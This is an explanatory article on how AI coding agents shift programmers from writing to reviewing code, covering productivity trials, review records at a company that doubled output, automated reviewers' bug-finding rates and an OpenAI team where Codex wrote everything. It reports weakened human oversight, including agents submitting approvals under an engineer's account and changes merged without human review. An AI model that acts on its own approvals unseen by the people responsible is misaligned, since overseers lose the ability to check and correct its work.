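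Older activity logs from before and after Copilot's introduction suggest a similar change among core developers. *GenAI as a coding partner*, a study of open-source projects, found that core developers reviewed 6.5% more code after Copilot arrived. Vella and Blincoe add that these developers' own coding output fell by 19%. But most of the growth in output came from less experienced contributors, so the core developers were largely reviewing other people's code rather than the output of their own assistants.

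### Belief and the clock

People can be badly wrong about how AI affects their time. The best-known evidence is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), a study by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their large open-source projects for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and METR randomly chose whether they could use AI on each one. When they could, they mostly used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

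The developers expected AI to cut the time per task by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%, but the tasks took 19% longer with AI. A task that would have taken 100 minutes without AI took 119 minutes with it. A developer who believed in the 20% saving would have guessed that the same task would take about 149 minutes without AI (119/0.8). The mistake is easy to make because nobody does the same task twice. The developers misjudged the comparison even though they had recorded their own working times.

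A second METR trial suggests that the slowdown has ended. It began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten developers from the first trial took 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more), and the 47 new participants took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include no effect, but METR (2026) considers the data unreliable and thinks the true speedup was probably larger. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One held back any task that would take two hours with AI and 20 without it.

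Agents also made tasks harder to time, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and then couldn't say how long either task had taken.

Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, about a quarter of them software engineers. The median respondent claimed to work three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable their work had become ranged from 1.4 to 2 times. One likely reason for the gap is that people now do things that weren't worth doing before, such as building a dashboard for data they could have read in a table. METR's own staff, who knew about the first trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. They may have been more realistic, or they may have given that trial's result too much weight.

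### Nine percent of the time

For the first trial, Becker and colleagues also labelled screen recordings in steps of about ten seconds. When developers could use AI, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting, waiting, reviewing the output and doing nothing visible. Reviewing and cleaning up AI output took about 9% of their time, and waiting took 4%. Although 75% said they read every line the AI wrote, reviewing took little of their time, partly because they still wrote much of the code themselves and accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions.

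Agents leave people with much less to write. In March 2026, Qiao, Haque and Hundhausen recorded ten experienced developers using GitHub Copilot's agent with Claude Sonnet 4.6 (*Beyond the Prompt*, 2026). The developers had to add pages for creating tournaments to an application that kept track of golf rounds. It had about 67,000 lines of code, and none of them had seen it before. They had up to two hours and 15 minutes for six tasks, and had to pass all the tests for one task before starting the next.

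Afterwards, the developers explained their process and how their solution worked. Three language models graded the explanations of the first two tasks by comparing what the developers said about their solution with the code they had submitted. Qiao and colleagues then grouped the developers by whether they were above the median for tests passed and for understanding. Two of the groups contain only one person each.

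| Group | Developers | Tests passed, of 136 | Understanding, of 14 | Time writing prompts | Time watching the agent | Time viewing code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Watchful Directors | 4 | 104.5 | 10.8 | not given | 24.7% | 1.5% |
| Hands-off Delegator | 1 | 112 | 0 | 17.5% | 11.7% | not given |
| Close Steerer | 1 | 31 | 10 | 10.6% | 38.0% | 0.7% |
| Detail Specifiers | 4 | 43.5 | 8.5 | 14.9% | 11.3% | 7.7% |

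On average, the ten developers spent about 19% of the session watching the agent and less than 5% viewing code. The figure for viewing code excludes time spent inspecting the agent's changes before accepting them, which Qiao and colleagues counted separately. Even so, these developers looked more like supervisors than reviewers at Google in 2016. The Watchful Directors rarely opened the code, but they checked the running application more than any other group and could explain what they had built.

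The developer who passed 112 tests told the interviewer, "No understanding; I didn't really look at any files." In about 30% of their prompts, this developer asked the agent to check its own work. The Close Steerer seldom asked for such checks and ran more tests by hand than anyone else, but made slow progress.

Watching the agent was more closely linked to understanding than to passing tests. People who scored high on understanding spent 16 percentage points more of their time watching than those who scored low. The gap between people who passed many tests and those who passed few was 5.5 points, and it almost disappears without one participant. A study of ten people can't establish that watching helps. Participants also had less need to read the code, because the researchers supplied the tests and nobody had to maintain the golf application afterwards.

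### What developers check, and what they take on trust

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) helps explain why people read so little. The three Microsoft researchers interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025, 12 of whom also worked at Microsoft. Most of the developers used agents every day.

They did much of their oversight before the agent wrote anything. They maintained instruction files, listed things that the agent must never delete, drafted plans with it and divided the work into small pieces. Once the agent was running, they rarely watched it, perhaps because small tasks finish too quickly to be worth watching. The developers in the golf study watched far more, perhaps because they had nothing else to do during a recorded session.

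The developers talked about reviewing the agent's work after it had finished more than any other kind of oversight. One read and approved every line, because colleagues who depended on the code might ask in a meeting exactly how it worked. Another was happy to let the agent "run wild" on a prototype. Several found the agent's code slower to read than their own, and some felt they had to reread all of it after each correction, in case the agent had changed something else. If a change takes 20 minutes to read and needs three corrections, reviewing it this way takes 80 minutes.

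Developers avoided some of this work by treating the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done, or by skimming its summaries. They also took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One developer argued that if people took full responsibility for the tests, they could treat the source code as a black box and let AI regenerate it whenever the requirements changed.

Developers also tended to trust the agent on subjects they didn't know. One had shipped a feature in Go after knowing the language for about a month, and said of the code, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Each line of the bill splitter's Go function also looks correct, but the function loses a cent on refunds.

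Seventeen interviews are too few to show how common these habits are, and company-wide records are better evidence of how much code people review. But the interviews show that a developer can be responsible for an agent's code, and call the work reviewing, without having read most of that code.

### Naur's theory of a program

Whether this matters depends partly on what programming produces. The Danish computer scientist Peter Naur argued in his 1985 essay *Programming as Theory Building* that its main product is the programmers' understanding of the program, rather than the program itself. He called this understanding a theory, in the philosopher Gilbert Ryle's sense. People who have a theory of something can do it well, and can also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

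According to Naur, a programmer who has the theory of a program can explain how its parts correspond to things in the world and why each part is the way it is. She also knows how best to change it when someone wants something new. With the bill splitter, for example, she would know that the odd cent goes to the first person on the list because nobody chose otherwise, and that a refund needs different arithmetic.

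Naur's main example was a compiler. The group that wrote it gave a second group the source code, full documentation and personal advice to help them extend it to a larger language. Several of the second group's proposals ignored facilities the compiler already had and would have added patches that spoiled its design. The original programmers saw this at once and found simple solutions within the existing structure. Naur concluded that no documentation could convey the whole theory. In his view, a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up, even if it is still running. He thought a new team would often do better to write a new program than to try to revive the old one.

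If Naur was right, approving code differs from writing it in more than who does the typing. A developer who approves an agent's work because it passes its tests may leave a team with a working program that nobody has a theory of. This would also limit the claim that specifying is programming, because a specification, like other documents, would not contain the theory.

But programmers have always inherited code from people who left, and many build a good theory of it by reading, running and changing it. They could do the same with an agent's code. An agent can also read a whole project in minutes and answer questions about it, which documentation could not do in 1985. And Naur's remedy, to discard the old program and write a new one, now takes much less work.

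The golf study supports both sides. The Hands-off Delegator had a program without a theory of it, much as Naur would have feared, but the Watchful Directors developed some understanding without writing or reading much code. Explaining two small tasks is an easier test than Naur's, though, because none of the participants had to come back months later and change the design.

### Who learns when AI writes the code

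A randomised trial gives stronger evidence about learning, though on a narrower question. Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, gave 52 programmers up to 35 minutes for two tasks with Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. None of them had used it before. Half had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could write the complete solution to both tasks on request. All 52 then took a quiz without AI on concepts, reading code and debugging, but not on writing code.

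Anthropic reported that the group with AI averaged 50% on the quiz and the group without it 67%. The gap was widest on debugging, the skill a reviewer needs to work out why an agent's code is wrong. The AI group finished about two minutes sooner, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Some participants spent more than 30% of the available time writing questions to the assistant. Shen and Tamkin think the group without AI learned more because they ran into errors and had to fix them on their own.

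Times and scores varied widely around the averages, depending on how people used the assistant. Those who handed over all the coding took 19.5 minutes and scored 39%, while those who asked only conceptual questions took 22 minutes and scored 65%. The highest-scoring group had the assistant write the code and then made sure they understood it, which took 24 minutes and led to a score of 86%. If that result holds up, people can have AI write code and still learn from it, provided they take a few more minutes to understand it. But Shen and Tamkin sorted just 26 people into six patterns of use, and the participants chose how to work, so those who asked for explanations may already have been keener to learn.

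More than half of the participants had been coding for at least seven years, although InfoQ (2026) described them as mostly junior. The drop in scores is therefore not just a problem for beginners. But the quiz came right after a single short session with a chat assistant, so it can't measure the effect of supervising agents on the same project for a year.

Other studies suggest the problem extends beyond new libraries. Research-Driven Engineering Leadership's *How does AI-assisted coding impact code comprehension?* describes research in which AI assistance cut the odds of correctly explaining code nearly in half. If 60% of people could explain their code without AI (odds of 60 to 40), halving the odds would lower that share to about 43%. Comprehension fell most on the tasks where AI had helped most.

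People also seem to notice that they have contributed less. In *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), students who used ChatGPT considered 44.6% of the code they submitted to be their own, compared with 80.8% for students who worked without AI.

Junior developers interviewed for *Verification-Conditioned Use* (2026) mostly thought they learned less deeply with AI than they would have by reading documentation and debugging. In 12 of 13 accounts, they no longer asked senior colleagues how to implement something or which library to use. They still asked about business rules, the project's conventions and the reasons for its architecture, which an AI model often can't find in the code.

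## What happened to code review at a company that doubled its output

Screen recordings follow a few developers for a few hours, but a company's records cover every pull request its developers open. He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, analysed such records from a mid-sized company that sells software to other businesses and has several hundred engineers. In June 2025 its chief technology officer emailed them a goal, to double engineering productivity within twelve months by adopting AI. The company would measure progress by merged pull requests per engineer per month. (Merging a pull request means adding its changes to the main code.)

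The company was young and enthusiastic about AI, and it paid for coding tools without a spending limit per person. Developers first used Cursor and then mostly Claude Code, on which the company spent $42 per developer in July 2025 and $856 in April 2026. The data covered 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Over that period, the share of pull requests with the company's label for AI-written work rose from almost zero to about 90%. The company supplied the records but took no part in the analysis.

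### How much of the increase came from AI

In early 2025 the average active developer opened 21.2 pull requests a month. By April 2026 the figure was 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

The records suggest that developers didn't meet the target by splitting the same work into smaller changes. The median pull request grew from 35 to 61 lines, and the share with ten lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. Developers were active on about 15 days a month, up from 14, so extra working days explain little of the increase in output. He and colleagues couldn't measure how useful the extra lines were, and pull requests don't show how much finished software reached customers.

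A before-and-after comparison also can't separate the effect of AI from everything else that changed at the company, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. Suppose a developer starts using AI and goes from 20 pull requests a month to 30, while colleagues who don't use it go from 20 to 24. Her output rose by a factor of 1.5 and theirs by 1.2, so the estimated effect of AI is a factor of 1.5/1.2 = 1.25. The method compares people with their own past because early adopters had opened more pull requests than others even before they used AI. Developers also started in different months, so the researchers could align each person's record to their own starting date instead of the date of the email.

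The method assumes that without AI, the people who adopted it would have followed the same trend as everyone else. The two groups' trends didn't differ measurably in the months before adoption, which supports the assumption but can't prove it.

The researchers' more cautious model has roughly this form:

`log(pull requests) = developer + month + 0.11 × uses AI + 0.025 × log(1 + AI lines so far)`

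The developer term represents each person's usual output, and the month term represents anything that raised or lowered everyone's output that month. "AI lines so far" counts the lines AI had written for that developer up to the previous month. In this model, starting to use AI is associated with about 12% more output, and each later doubling of the accumulated lines with about 1.7% more. At developers' April 2026 level of use, the two AI terms add up to 0.38, which corresponds to about 1.46 times the output (e^0.38 ≈ 1.46).

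The estimate of 1.46 is lower than 2.09 mainly because output rose in early 2026 for everyone, including the few people with no recorded AI use, and the month term absorbs that shared increase. Some of the increase may still have come from AI, for example from automated reviewers that sped up everybody's work or from tools that weren't in the usage logs. He and colleagues conclude that AI multiplied the company's output by between 1.5 and 2.09, and that they can't narrow the range with their data.

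Even the lower figure is uncertain. Productive developers accumulate AI-written lines faster, so part of the gain from accumulated use may reflect their existing productivity. The comparison group was also small, and 36 of its 113 members had opened at least one pull request with the AI label. Estimates of the average effect of adoption, without a separate term for accumulated use, range from 14% to 42% depending on the statistical method.

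Another software company reported a similarly large gain. It set out to double its productivity in a year and reached 2.5 times the throughput, according to Honeycomb's *30 to 70 PRs a Day*. Appajodu and Boyapati's *Scaling Code Reviews* describes a much smaller increase at Salesforce, where code volume rose by about 30%. He et al. consider the company they studied closer to an upper limit than to an industry average, and they found little gain in its older code.

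### More changes than reviewers

The company also had more developers by the end, so total pull requests rose to 3.1 times their early-2025 level, while the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times. Each reviewer therefore had about twice as many pull requests.

He and colleagues separated two kinds of human review. A substantive review includes at least one comment from a person, while a silent approval accepts the change without comment. The share of pull requests with either kind fell from 89% to 68%. Most of the drop was in substantive review, which fell from 39% to 21%.

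Shares alone can be misleading about the amount of reviewing, because the total number of pull requests was growing so fast. The table converts the shares to volumes by setting all pull requests in early 2025 to 1 and multiplying the later shares by 3.1.

| Human review | Share before | Share at the end | Volume before | Volume at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 39% | 21% | 0.39 | 0.65 |
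| Silent approval only | 50% | 47% | 0.50 | 1.46 |
| None | 11% | 32% | 0.11 | 0.99 |
| All pull requests | 100% | 100% | 1.00 | 3.10 |

These volumes are approximate because the published shares are rounded, the shares and totals may not cover exactly the same months, and the silent approvals were calculated by subtracting one share from another.

The share of pull requests with comments had nearly halved, but people at the company still commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before. Silent approvals almost tripled. The number of changes that no human reviewed rose about ninefold, until it nearly equalled the company's entire output in early 2025.

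Automated review grew fastest. The share of pull requests that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to 84%. As a multiple of the total number of pull requests at the start, the number reviewed by AI rose from 0.19 to about 2.6. Many of the AI-reviewed pull requests also had a human review. Late in the study, the company began sending some pull requests through AI review and automatic approval, with no person involved.

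When He and colleagues compared pull requests of similar size by the same author in the same month, those labeled as AI were no less likely to get a human review. They received about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review. They didn't go through more rounds of revision, so the delay was probably not due to extra corrections. Review seems to have declined because there was too much code to review, not because developers stopped checking code that AI wrote.

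The waiting times fit this explanation. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of pull requests with a substantive review took at least 63 hours from the first saved change to merging. That figure peaked at about 114 hours in 2025 and was still around 73 in 2026. For all pull requests, it peaked near 66 hours and then fell. The company caught up by putting fewer changes through substantive review.

### Reviewers, approvers or neither

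The median reviewer commented on about three pull requests a month both before and after the surge, but silently approved roughly twice as many after it. The table shows a similar pattern. Because there were 1.5 times as many reviewers after the surge, substantive reviews per person rose by only about 10%, while silent approvals per person nearly doubled.

These programmers came to approve their colleagues' code more than they reviewed it, and they did neither for about a third of changes. If the strong form of the second claim were true, we would expect a large increase in careful reading. But developers commented on only three pull requests a month each, which left most of the month for other work, while opening 44 each, mostly with AI.

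The records could miss a good deal of reading, though. A developer may study an agent's code closely before opening the pull request, and the review history won't show it. Such reading is much of what Vella and Blincoe call supervisory engineering work. Reviewers can also read carefully and approve without comment, and most approvals at Google had no comments even before AI. At this company, an automated reviewer may have raised the obvious points first, leaving people with less to add.

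Written comments don't reliably show that someone read the code either. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) classifies human comments on pull requests in popular open-source projects. When an agent had written the code, 28% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as to fix a failing check, compared with under 2% for code written by people in a comparable set of projects. The other comments ranged from detailed criticism to "thanks" and "lgtm" ("looks good to me"). A count of substantive reviews includes the instructions and these short replies unless researchers remove them.

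Duma and colleagues also found that 61% of the agents' pull requests received no review from a human or a machine. That figure partly reflects which projects accept agents' work. In projects that had pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' and 35% of the people's went unreviewed. Agents' and people's pull requests differed more clearly in who reviewed them. Of those that were reviewed, humans alone reviewed 8% of the agents' and 25% of the people's.

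An approval under a person's name may not come from that person. *Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) examines a three-person engineering team at a London startup where Manji was the technical lead. The team merged 263 changes in two weeks of October 2026. For 71 of them, the only approval was one that an agent had submitted through Manji's account. Manji had made some of those decisions and left others to the agents, but had kept no record of which. GitHub, which hosted the code, displayed them all as ordinary approvals by Manji.

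One of the other two engineers on the team also used agents to review code. The agents read the changed lines, ran the tests and drafted the comments, and the engineer checked their findings and decided what to post. Such a review would count as substantive under He and colleagues' definition. The engineer said the work had moved from reading code towards making decisions, such as whether to block a change. Both engineers said their reviews made a difference when they compared the code with something outside it, such as real data or extreme values. For the bill splitter, that would mean entering a refund and adding up the shares instead of rereading the Go function.

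The meaning of an approval could become even less clear. In September 2026, GitHub's *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests* (2026) announced that administrators could let its AI reviewer give formal approvals, an option that is off by default.

### What the automated reviewers catch

The 84% figure measures how often an AI tool looked at a change, not how many bugs it found. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested AI reviewers on 1,000 pull requests from open-source projects, all known to contain a bug. In half of them, a human reviewer had caught the bug before merging, and in the other half, somebody had found it later. An AI reviewer succeeded if one of its first five comments identified the bug.

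The best model, Claude Opus 5, succeeded 71.9% of the time. Opus 4.6, the newest of the major models that He and colleagues list for their study period, succeeded 47.7% of the time. If the company's automated reviewers performed at about that level, they missed many of the bugs in the changes they checked. Private code also appears to be harder to review. Performance dropped by up to 25.5% on 800 pull requests from two very large company repositories. Only 23% of the bugs there were visible in the changed lines themselves, compared with 46% in the open-source projects. Finding the others required knowledge of the rest of the system.

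AI reviewers are improving quickly. Yang and colleagues found that they were better than human reviewers at finding severe bugs but worse at spotting code that would be hard to maintain. Combining the best model's findings with those of the original human reviewers raised the success rate to 82.1%. A company that replaces human reviewers with AI may therefore catch more serious bugs but end up with code that is harder to change.

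Automated review can also raise measured rates of review without any increase in human review. Anthropic's *Bringing Code Review to Claude Code* (2026) reported that output per engineer had tripled in a year and that code review had become a bottleneck. The share of the company's pull requests that received substantive comments rose from 16% to 54% after it introduced its AI reviewer. The second figure includes comments by the AI, which He and colleagues would not count, so human review at Anthropic could have stayed the same or declined.

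He and colleagues recommend that companies decide in advance which changes can go without human review, and keep track of the code that people no longer read. At the company they studied, changes seem to have gone without human review partly because of the workload. The Claude Code team at Anthropic chooses more deliberately. According to Willison, its members still review critical changes by hand but increasingly leave the "outer layers" of the product to automated review.

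### What the revert rate can't show

The share of the company's pull requests that reviewers accepted stayed about the same. The share that were reverts, which undo earlier changes, stayed about the same or declined slightly. One might expect more reverts if review had let through much more bad code.

The acceptance rate is the weaker evidence because it depends on the reviewers' standards as well as on the code. The rate could stay the same if the code got worse and reviewers became more lenient. Reviewers' decisions are also inconsistent. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), open-source maintainers accepted only 68% of the reference solutions, which their projects had already merged.

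Reverts at least happen after the code is in use, but they are rare and only some kinds of failure lead to them. According to *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026), developers reverted 1.1% of Claude Code's changes to open-source projects and 1.6% of changes made by people. Most bugs probably never lead to a revert. Somebody who discovers, perhaps months later, that the bill splitter loses a cent on refunds would more likely add a line to fix it than remove the whole function. AI makes such fixes easier, so the revert rate could fall even if the code contained more bugs.

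Growth in volume can also lower the revert rate. Suppose a company merges 1,000 pull requests a month and reverts 20 of them, or 2%. If it then adds 1,000 harmless ones, the rate drops to 1%, even though the risky changes go wrong as often as before. At the company He and colleagues studied, reverts per developer increased, but more slowly than pull requests overall. In a version of their model without separate month terms, reverts grew by a factor of 1.4 and all pull requests by a factor of 1.8.

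Pull requests with the AI label were also 6.7 percentage points less likely to be reverts. This doesn't show that AI-written code was reverted less often, because a developer can revert an agent's change without using AI, and that revert won't carry the label.

Bug fixes per developer grew the most, to 2.6 times their earlier number in the same model, compared with 2.1 times for new features. This could mean that AI was introducing more bugs, that developers were fixing old bugs they had put off, or that AI tools are more likely to label a change as a fix.

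To check the first possibility, He and colleagues counted how often the author of a pull request opened a bug fix in the same repository within seven days. This happened 5.3 percentage points more often after an AI-written pull request than after others. But authors also opened a new feature 4.8 points more often, and the difference between the two effects could easily be due to chance. People who had just used AI were busier in general, not just with bug fixes. The check misses any bug that a colleague fixed, and it doesn't show whether a fix was related to the earlier change.

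He and colleagues treat all this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality. They don't rule out slower damage, such as code becoming more complicated or fewer people understanding it, which would show up only when somebody had to change the code. The share of AI-written pull requests rose most steeply after November 2025, so much of that code was less than six months old when the data ended.

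## An OpenAI team that wrote no code by hand

Developers at the company that He and colleagues studied could still choose to write code themselves. Ryan Lopopolo, an engineer at OpenAI, did not allow this on a small team that included him, and left all the writing to Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Lopopolo described the team's first five months in *Harness engineering* (2026).

The team started with an empty repository in late August 2025. Five months later, the repository held about a million lines, and the team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests. Codex had written everything, including the tests, the documentation and the team's internal tools. Three engineers directed the work at first, and by February 2026 there were seven. People could review pull requests before they were merged but weren't required to.

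The product was a desktop application containing an AI agent for office work. Hundreds of people at OpenAI had used it, some of them daily, and a few outsiders were testing it. Lopopolo estimated that the project took about a tenth of the time it would have taken by hand, but nobody built it that way for comparison, and METR's first trial showed how far off such estimates can be. OpenAI also sells Codex, so it has a reason to present the project as a success.

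### What the engineers did instead

In Latent Space's podcast interview *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires*, Lopopolo said that for the first month and a half he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. One early goal was to have an agent deal with outage alerts, which arrived in the messaging service Slack, but Lopopolo recalled in *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo* that the agent couldn't read Slack. To connect it, the team first needed a way to manage passwords, which needed access to the computer's password store, which needed rules for handling secrets safely. Some goals broke down into six or more such layers. When Codex failed at something, the engineers looked for what was missing and had Codex build that first, rather than telling it to try harder.

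Lopopolo calls this harness engineering. The harness consists of the documents, tests, automatic checks and tools that surround a coding agent and constrain its work.

Engineers requested changes by describing them in prompts. Codex wrote the code, reviewed it, asked other agents for reviews, and revised it until those agents approved it. The engineers decided what to build next, turned user feedback into acceptance criteria (statements of what a finished change must do), and judged the results.

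They also gave Codex ways to check its own work. It could start a separate copy of the application for each change, click through the interface, take screenshots, and search the logs and performance measurements. The team could therefore make quite exact requests in English, such as Lopopolo's example of ensuring that the service starts in under 800 milliseconds. Without the measurements, Codex could not have checked whether it had succeeded. By February, Codex could start from a bug report, record a video of the failure, fix the bug, record a second video of the application working, and merge the change.

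A video can be convincing even if it covers few cases. A recording of the bill splitter dividing $100.00 three ways wouldn't show that it loses a cent on refunds.

A product manager and a designer also specified features. The product manager described a way for users to teach the product's agent about their work, and had a working version by the end of the week without talking to the engineers. The designer's attempt at scheduled tasks went less well. The designer wanted to find out how people would use the interface, but the feature also needed a backend, and Lopopolo thinks the scheduler ended up in the code that draws the screen. The team removed the feature. Users might never have noticed the problem, but the engineers would have had to maintain the code. They had not yet written down their requirements for its structure. After that, the designer built interfaces with no backend, and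 the team measured whether people tried to use them.

### A table of contents instead of a manual

At first the team put everything Codex should know into one large file, AGENTS.md, which Codex reads at the start of every task. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so the instructions crowded out the task and the code. Codex missed some rules and gave too much weight to others, because the file marked everything as important and didn't show which rules mattered for a particular change. The rules also went out of date, which was hard to detect automatically in one long file.

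The team cut AGENTS.md to about 100 lines, which mainly list where to find information. It moved the rest to a folder of documents, including designs, plans, product descriptions, and security and reliability rules, and Codex opens the ones it needs. The team also had to add decisions people had made in chat threads or Google Docs to this folder, since Codex couldn't access them elsewhere.

If Codex changes one of these documents without updating the documents linked to it, the build (the automatic process that assembles and tests the program) fails, much as it would with a compiler error. This check can't verify that the new text is true, so another agent regularly compares the documents with the code and proposes corrections.

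The repository had no description of the product's features until a former product manager joined the team as an engineer and noticed that it was missing. Codex wrote one from the code, people reviewed it, and agents now use it to test the main things that users do. Like Paltenghi and Chandra's recovered specifications, the description could present a mistake in the code as an intended feature.

### Turning sentences into checks

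When a missing timeout set off an alert, Lopopolo would ask Codex to add one and to write a rule in the reliability document that all network calls must have a timeout, so that the program doesn't wait forever for an answer. But the agent may not find or follow a written rule. Lopopolo wrote that when documentation falls short, the team turns the rule into code.

It did this mostly with linters, programs that examine source code without running it. According to AI Engineer's *Harness Engineering*, the conference's summary of a talk by Lopopolo, a linter can require every network call to have a timeout and to retry after a failure. People had not been reliable about this either. Lopopolo admitted in the talk that he had fixed such bugs one at a time and then ignored the wider problem, according to YouTLDR's transcript, *Harness Engineering* (2026).

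The table gives some of the team's rules and, in the last column, a question that each check leaves open.

| Rule in English | Automatic check | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Network calls need a timeout | Rejects calls without one | Is the time limit sensible? |
| Keep files short | Rejects files over 350 lines | Is the code divided well? |
| Use curly quotation marks | Rejects straight ones in documents and web pages | Is the text clear? |
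| Keep the layers of the program separate | Rejects forbidden connections between layers | Is each piece in the right layer? |

The error messages explain how to fix the problem, so Codex gets a rule right after breaking it, rather than with hundreds of others at the start.

The team's experience counts against the idea that English alone can serve as a programming language. English has nothing like FLOW-MATIC's compulsory OTHERWISE, so the team had to enforce its rules with linters. But Codex wrote the linters too, from requests in English. People worked entirely in English but relied on code to make sure that an agent did what they had asked.

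Turning a sentence into a check also forces a person or a model to make it more exact. "All network calls" might or might not include calls between two programs on the same computer. A linter that looks for the function `fetch` catches such calls only if they use it. The rule may also have exceptions its author didn't consider. If a payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost, an automatic retry could charge the customer twice. One of Latent Space's interviewers worried about permanent rules for this reason, and Lopopolo replied that the agents' prompts allow them to push back. That helps with a written instruction, but a failing check blocks a justified exception until somebody changes the check.

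Some rules are too vague for a linter, so the team had other agents review each pull request against its documents on topics such as security or reliability. At first Codex acted on every comment, and some pull requests kept being revised and were never finished. The team then told the reviewing agents to favour merging and to raise only serious problems, and allowed Codex to postpone or reject suggestions.

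Lopopolo has compared a language model to a "fuzzy compiler" whose output the harness limits to acceptable programs. Replacing the model would be like replacing the part of a compiler that generates machine code, which changes the instructions but not what the program means. The comparison fits the team's experience only in part, because programmers seldom have to rework their build system for a new version of a compiler. With GPT-5.3, Codex could run commands in the background and became less likely to wait for slow ones, so the team reworked its build system to make builds finish in under a minute.

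Codex also differs from a compiler in that it reads the existing code and copies the patterns it finds there, while a compiler translates a program without looking at the machine code it produced before. The million lines were therefore part of the instructions for the next change. If the team had deleted the code and kept only the documents, Codex would probably have built a noticeably different application.

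### How long it would take to read

A million lines over 1,500 pull requests averages about 667 lines per pull request. Lopopolo says the team averaged 3.5 pull requests per engineer per day, which at that size works out to about 2,333 lines per engineer per day.

Chris Kemerer and Mark Paulk reported in 2009 that 200 lines an hour or less was an effective speed for reviewing code, and that reviewers working at that speed found more than half of the defects. At 200 lines an hour, one engineer's daily output would take 11.7 hours to read. Kemerer and Paulk studied people checking their own small programs, so unfamiliar code in a large application could take longer.

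In *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo*, Lopopolo said that about 250,000 of the million lines were Markdown rather than code. Some of these lines are manuals for outside software, which nobody on the team needs to proofread. Others are prompts that determine how the product's agents behave, and an error there matters as much as one in the code. The table shows the reading time with and without the Markdown, at 3.5 pull requests a day and at the 14 a day that the team reached later. It assumes that the average size of a pull request didn't change.

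| Pull requests a day | Lines counted | Lines a day | Hours at 400 lines an hour | Hours at 200 lines an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.5 | All | 2,333 | 5.8 | 11.7 |
| 3.5 | Without Markdown | 1,750 | 4.4 | 8.8 |
| 14 | All | 9,333 | 23.3 | 46.7 |
| 14 | Without Markdown | 7,000 | 17.5 | 35.0 |

A fast reader could just about have kept up at the earlier rate, with little time for anything else, but nobody could have kept up at the later one. These figures are probably too low, because they are based on the million lines that remained after five months, and a reviewer would also have had to read the lines that Codex wrote and later replaced.

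The figure of 14 comes from Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026), which is based on a conversation with Lopopolo in London. It reports that each engineer went from 3.5 pull requests a week to 70 as OpenAI released better models. The starting point must be wrong, since three engineers at 3.5 a week would have merged about 230 pull requests in five months, not 1,500. The figure of 3.5 a day fits much better, since three engineers would reach about 1,600 working every day, and four would reach about 1,500 working only weekdays. Measured from 3.5 a day, the rise to 70 a week was fourfold, not twentyfold. Part of the rise came early. According to Latent Space, Lopopolo said the rate went from 3.5 a day in December to between five and ten in January, after the team switched to GPT-5.2 and with no other work on the repository.

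### Fridays, and reviews after merging

Codex copied bad patterns as readily as good ones, so the bad ones spread. For a while the engineers spent every Friday cleaning up what they called "AI slop", and they couldn't keep up. In the London talk, Lopopolo described these Fridays as "garbage collection day", when the engineers gathered the week's recurring complaints from code reviews and turned them into documents, checks and instructions for agents that review code.

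Codex later took over much of the cleanup. It regularly searches the code for departures from the team's written principles and opens small pull requests to correct them. Lopopolo wrote that people can review most of these in under a minute. Someone who reads 400 lines an hour gets through about seven lines in a minute, so either most of these changes are tiny or the reviewer only glances at them.

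Lopopolo told Latent Space that most human review of the team's code now happens after merging, although ZenML's *Zero Human-Written Code* (2026) says that the team does none. He looks at a sample of the code to see where the agents are struggling, as the technical lead of a 500-person organisation might. A person also has to approve a basic test of the application before each release. Unlike the software company StrongDM, the team therefore didn't ban human review.

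People still read some of the English closely. In the London talk, Lopopolo said he lets agents work directly from a ticket where possible, because he would rarely read a plan. But if an agent will follow a plan, he recommends that a person review every line first, since an unread plan may contain instructions nobody wants. In *Building Symphony*, Lopopolo's colleague describes judging "proof of work" packets instead of steering each agent, and says the team set up a way for agents to record videos of their testing.

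The engineers often don't know what the code looks like. A colleague replaced the tool that Codex used to operate the application, and Lopopolo didn't find out until about three weeks later. The team holds a 45-minute meeting every day, largely to tell one another what has changed. Naur would have seen this as a sign that no one had the theory of the program. The engineers seem to understand how the program's parts should fit together and why, since they chose the rules for that themselves, but this doesn't mean they know how a particular part works.

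### Böckeler's assessment

Böckeler (2026), in *Harness Engineering*, a memo on Martin Fowler's website, welcomed the detail in OpenAI's account but noted the company's interest in people believing that AI can maintain code. She also pointed out that all the measures it described were meant to keep the code well organised and easy to change. She found no explanation of how the team verified that the application did what it should.

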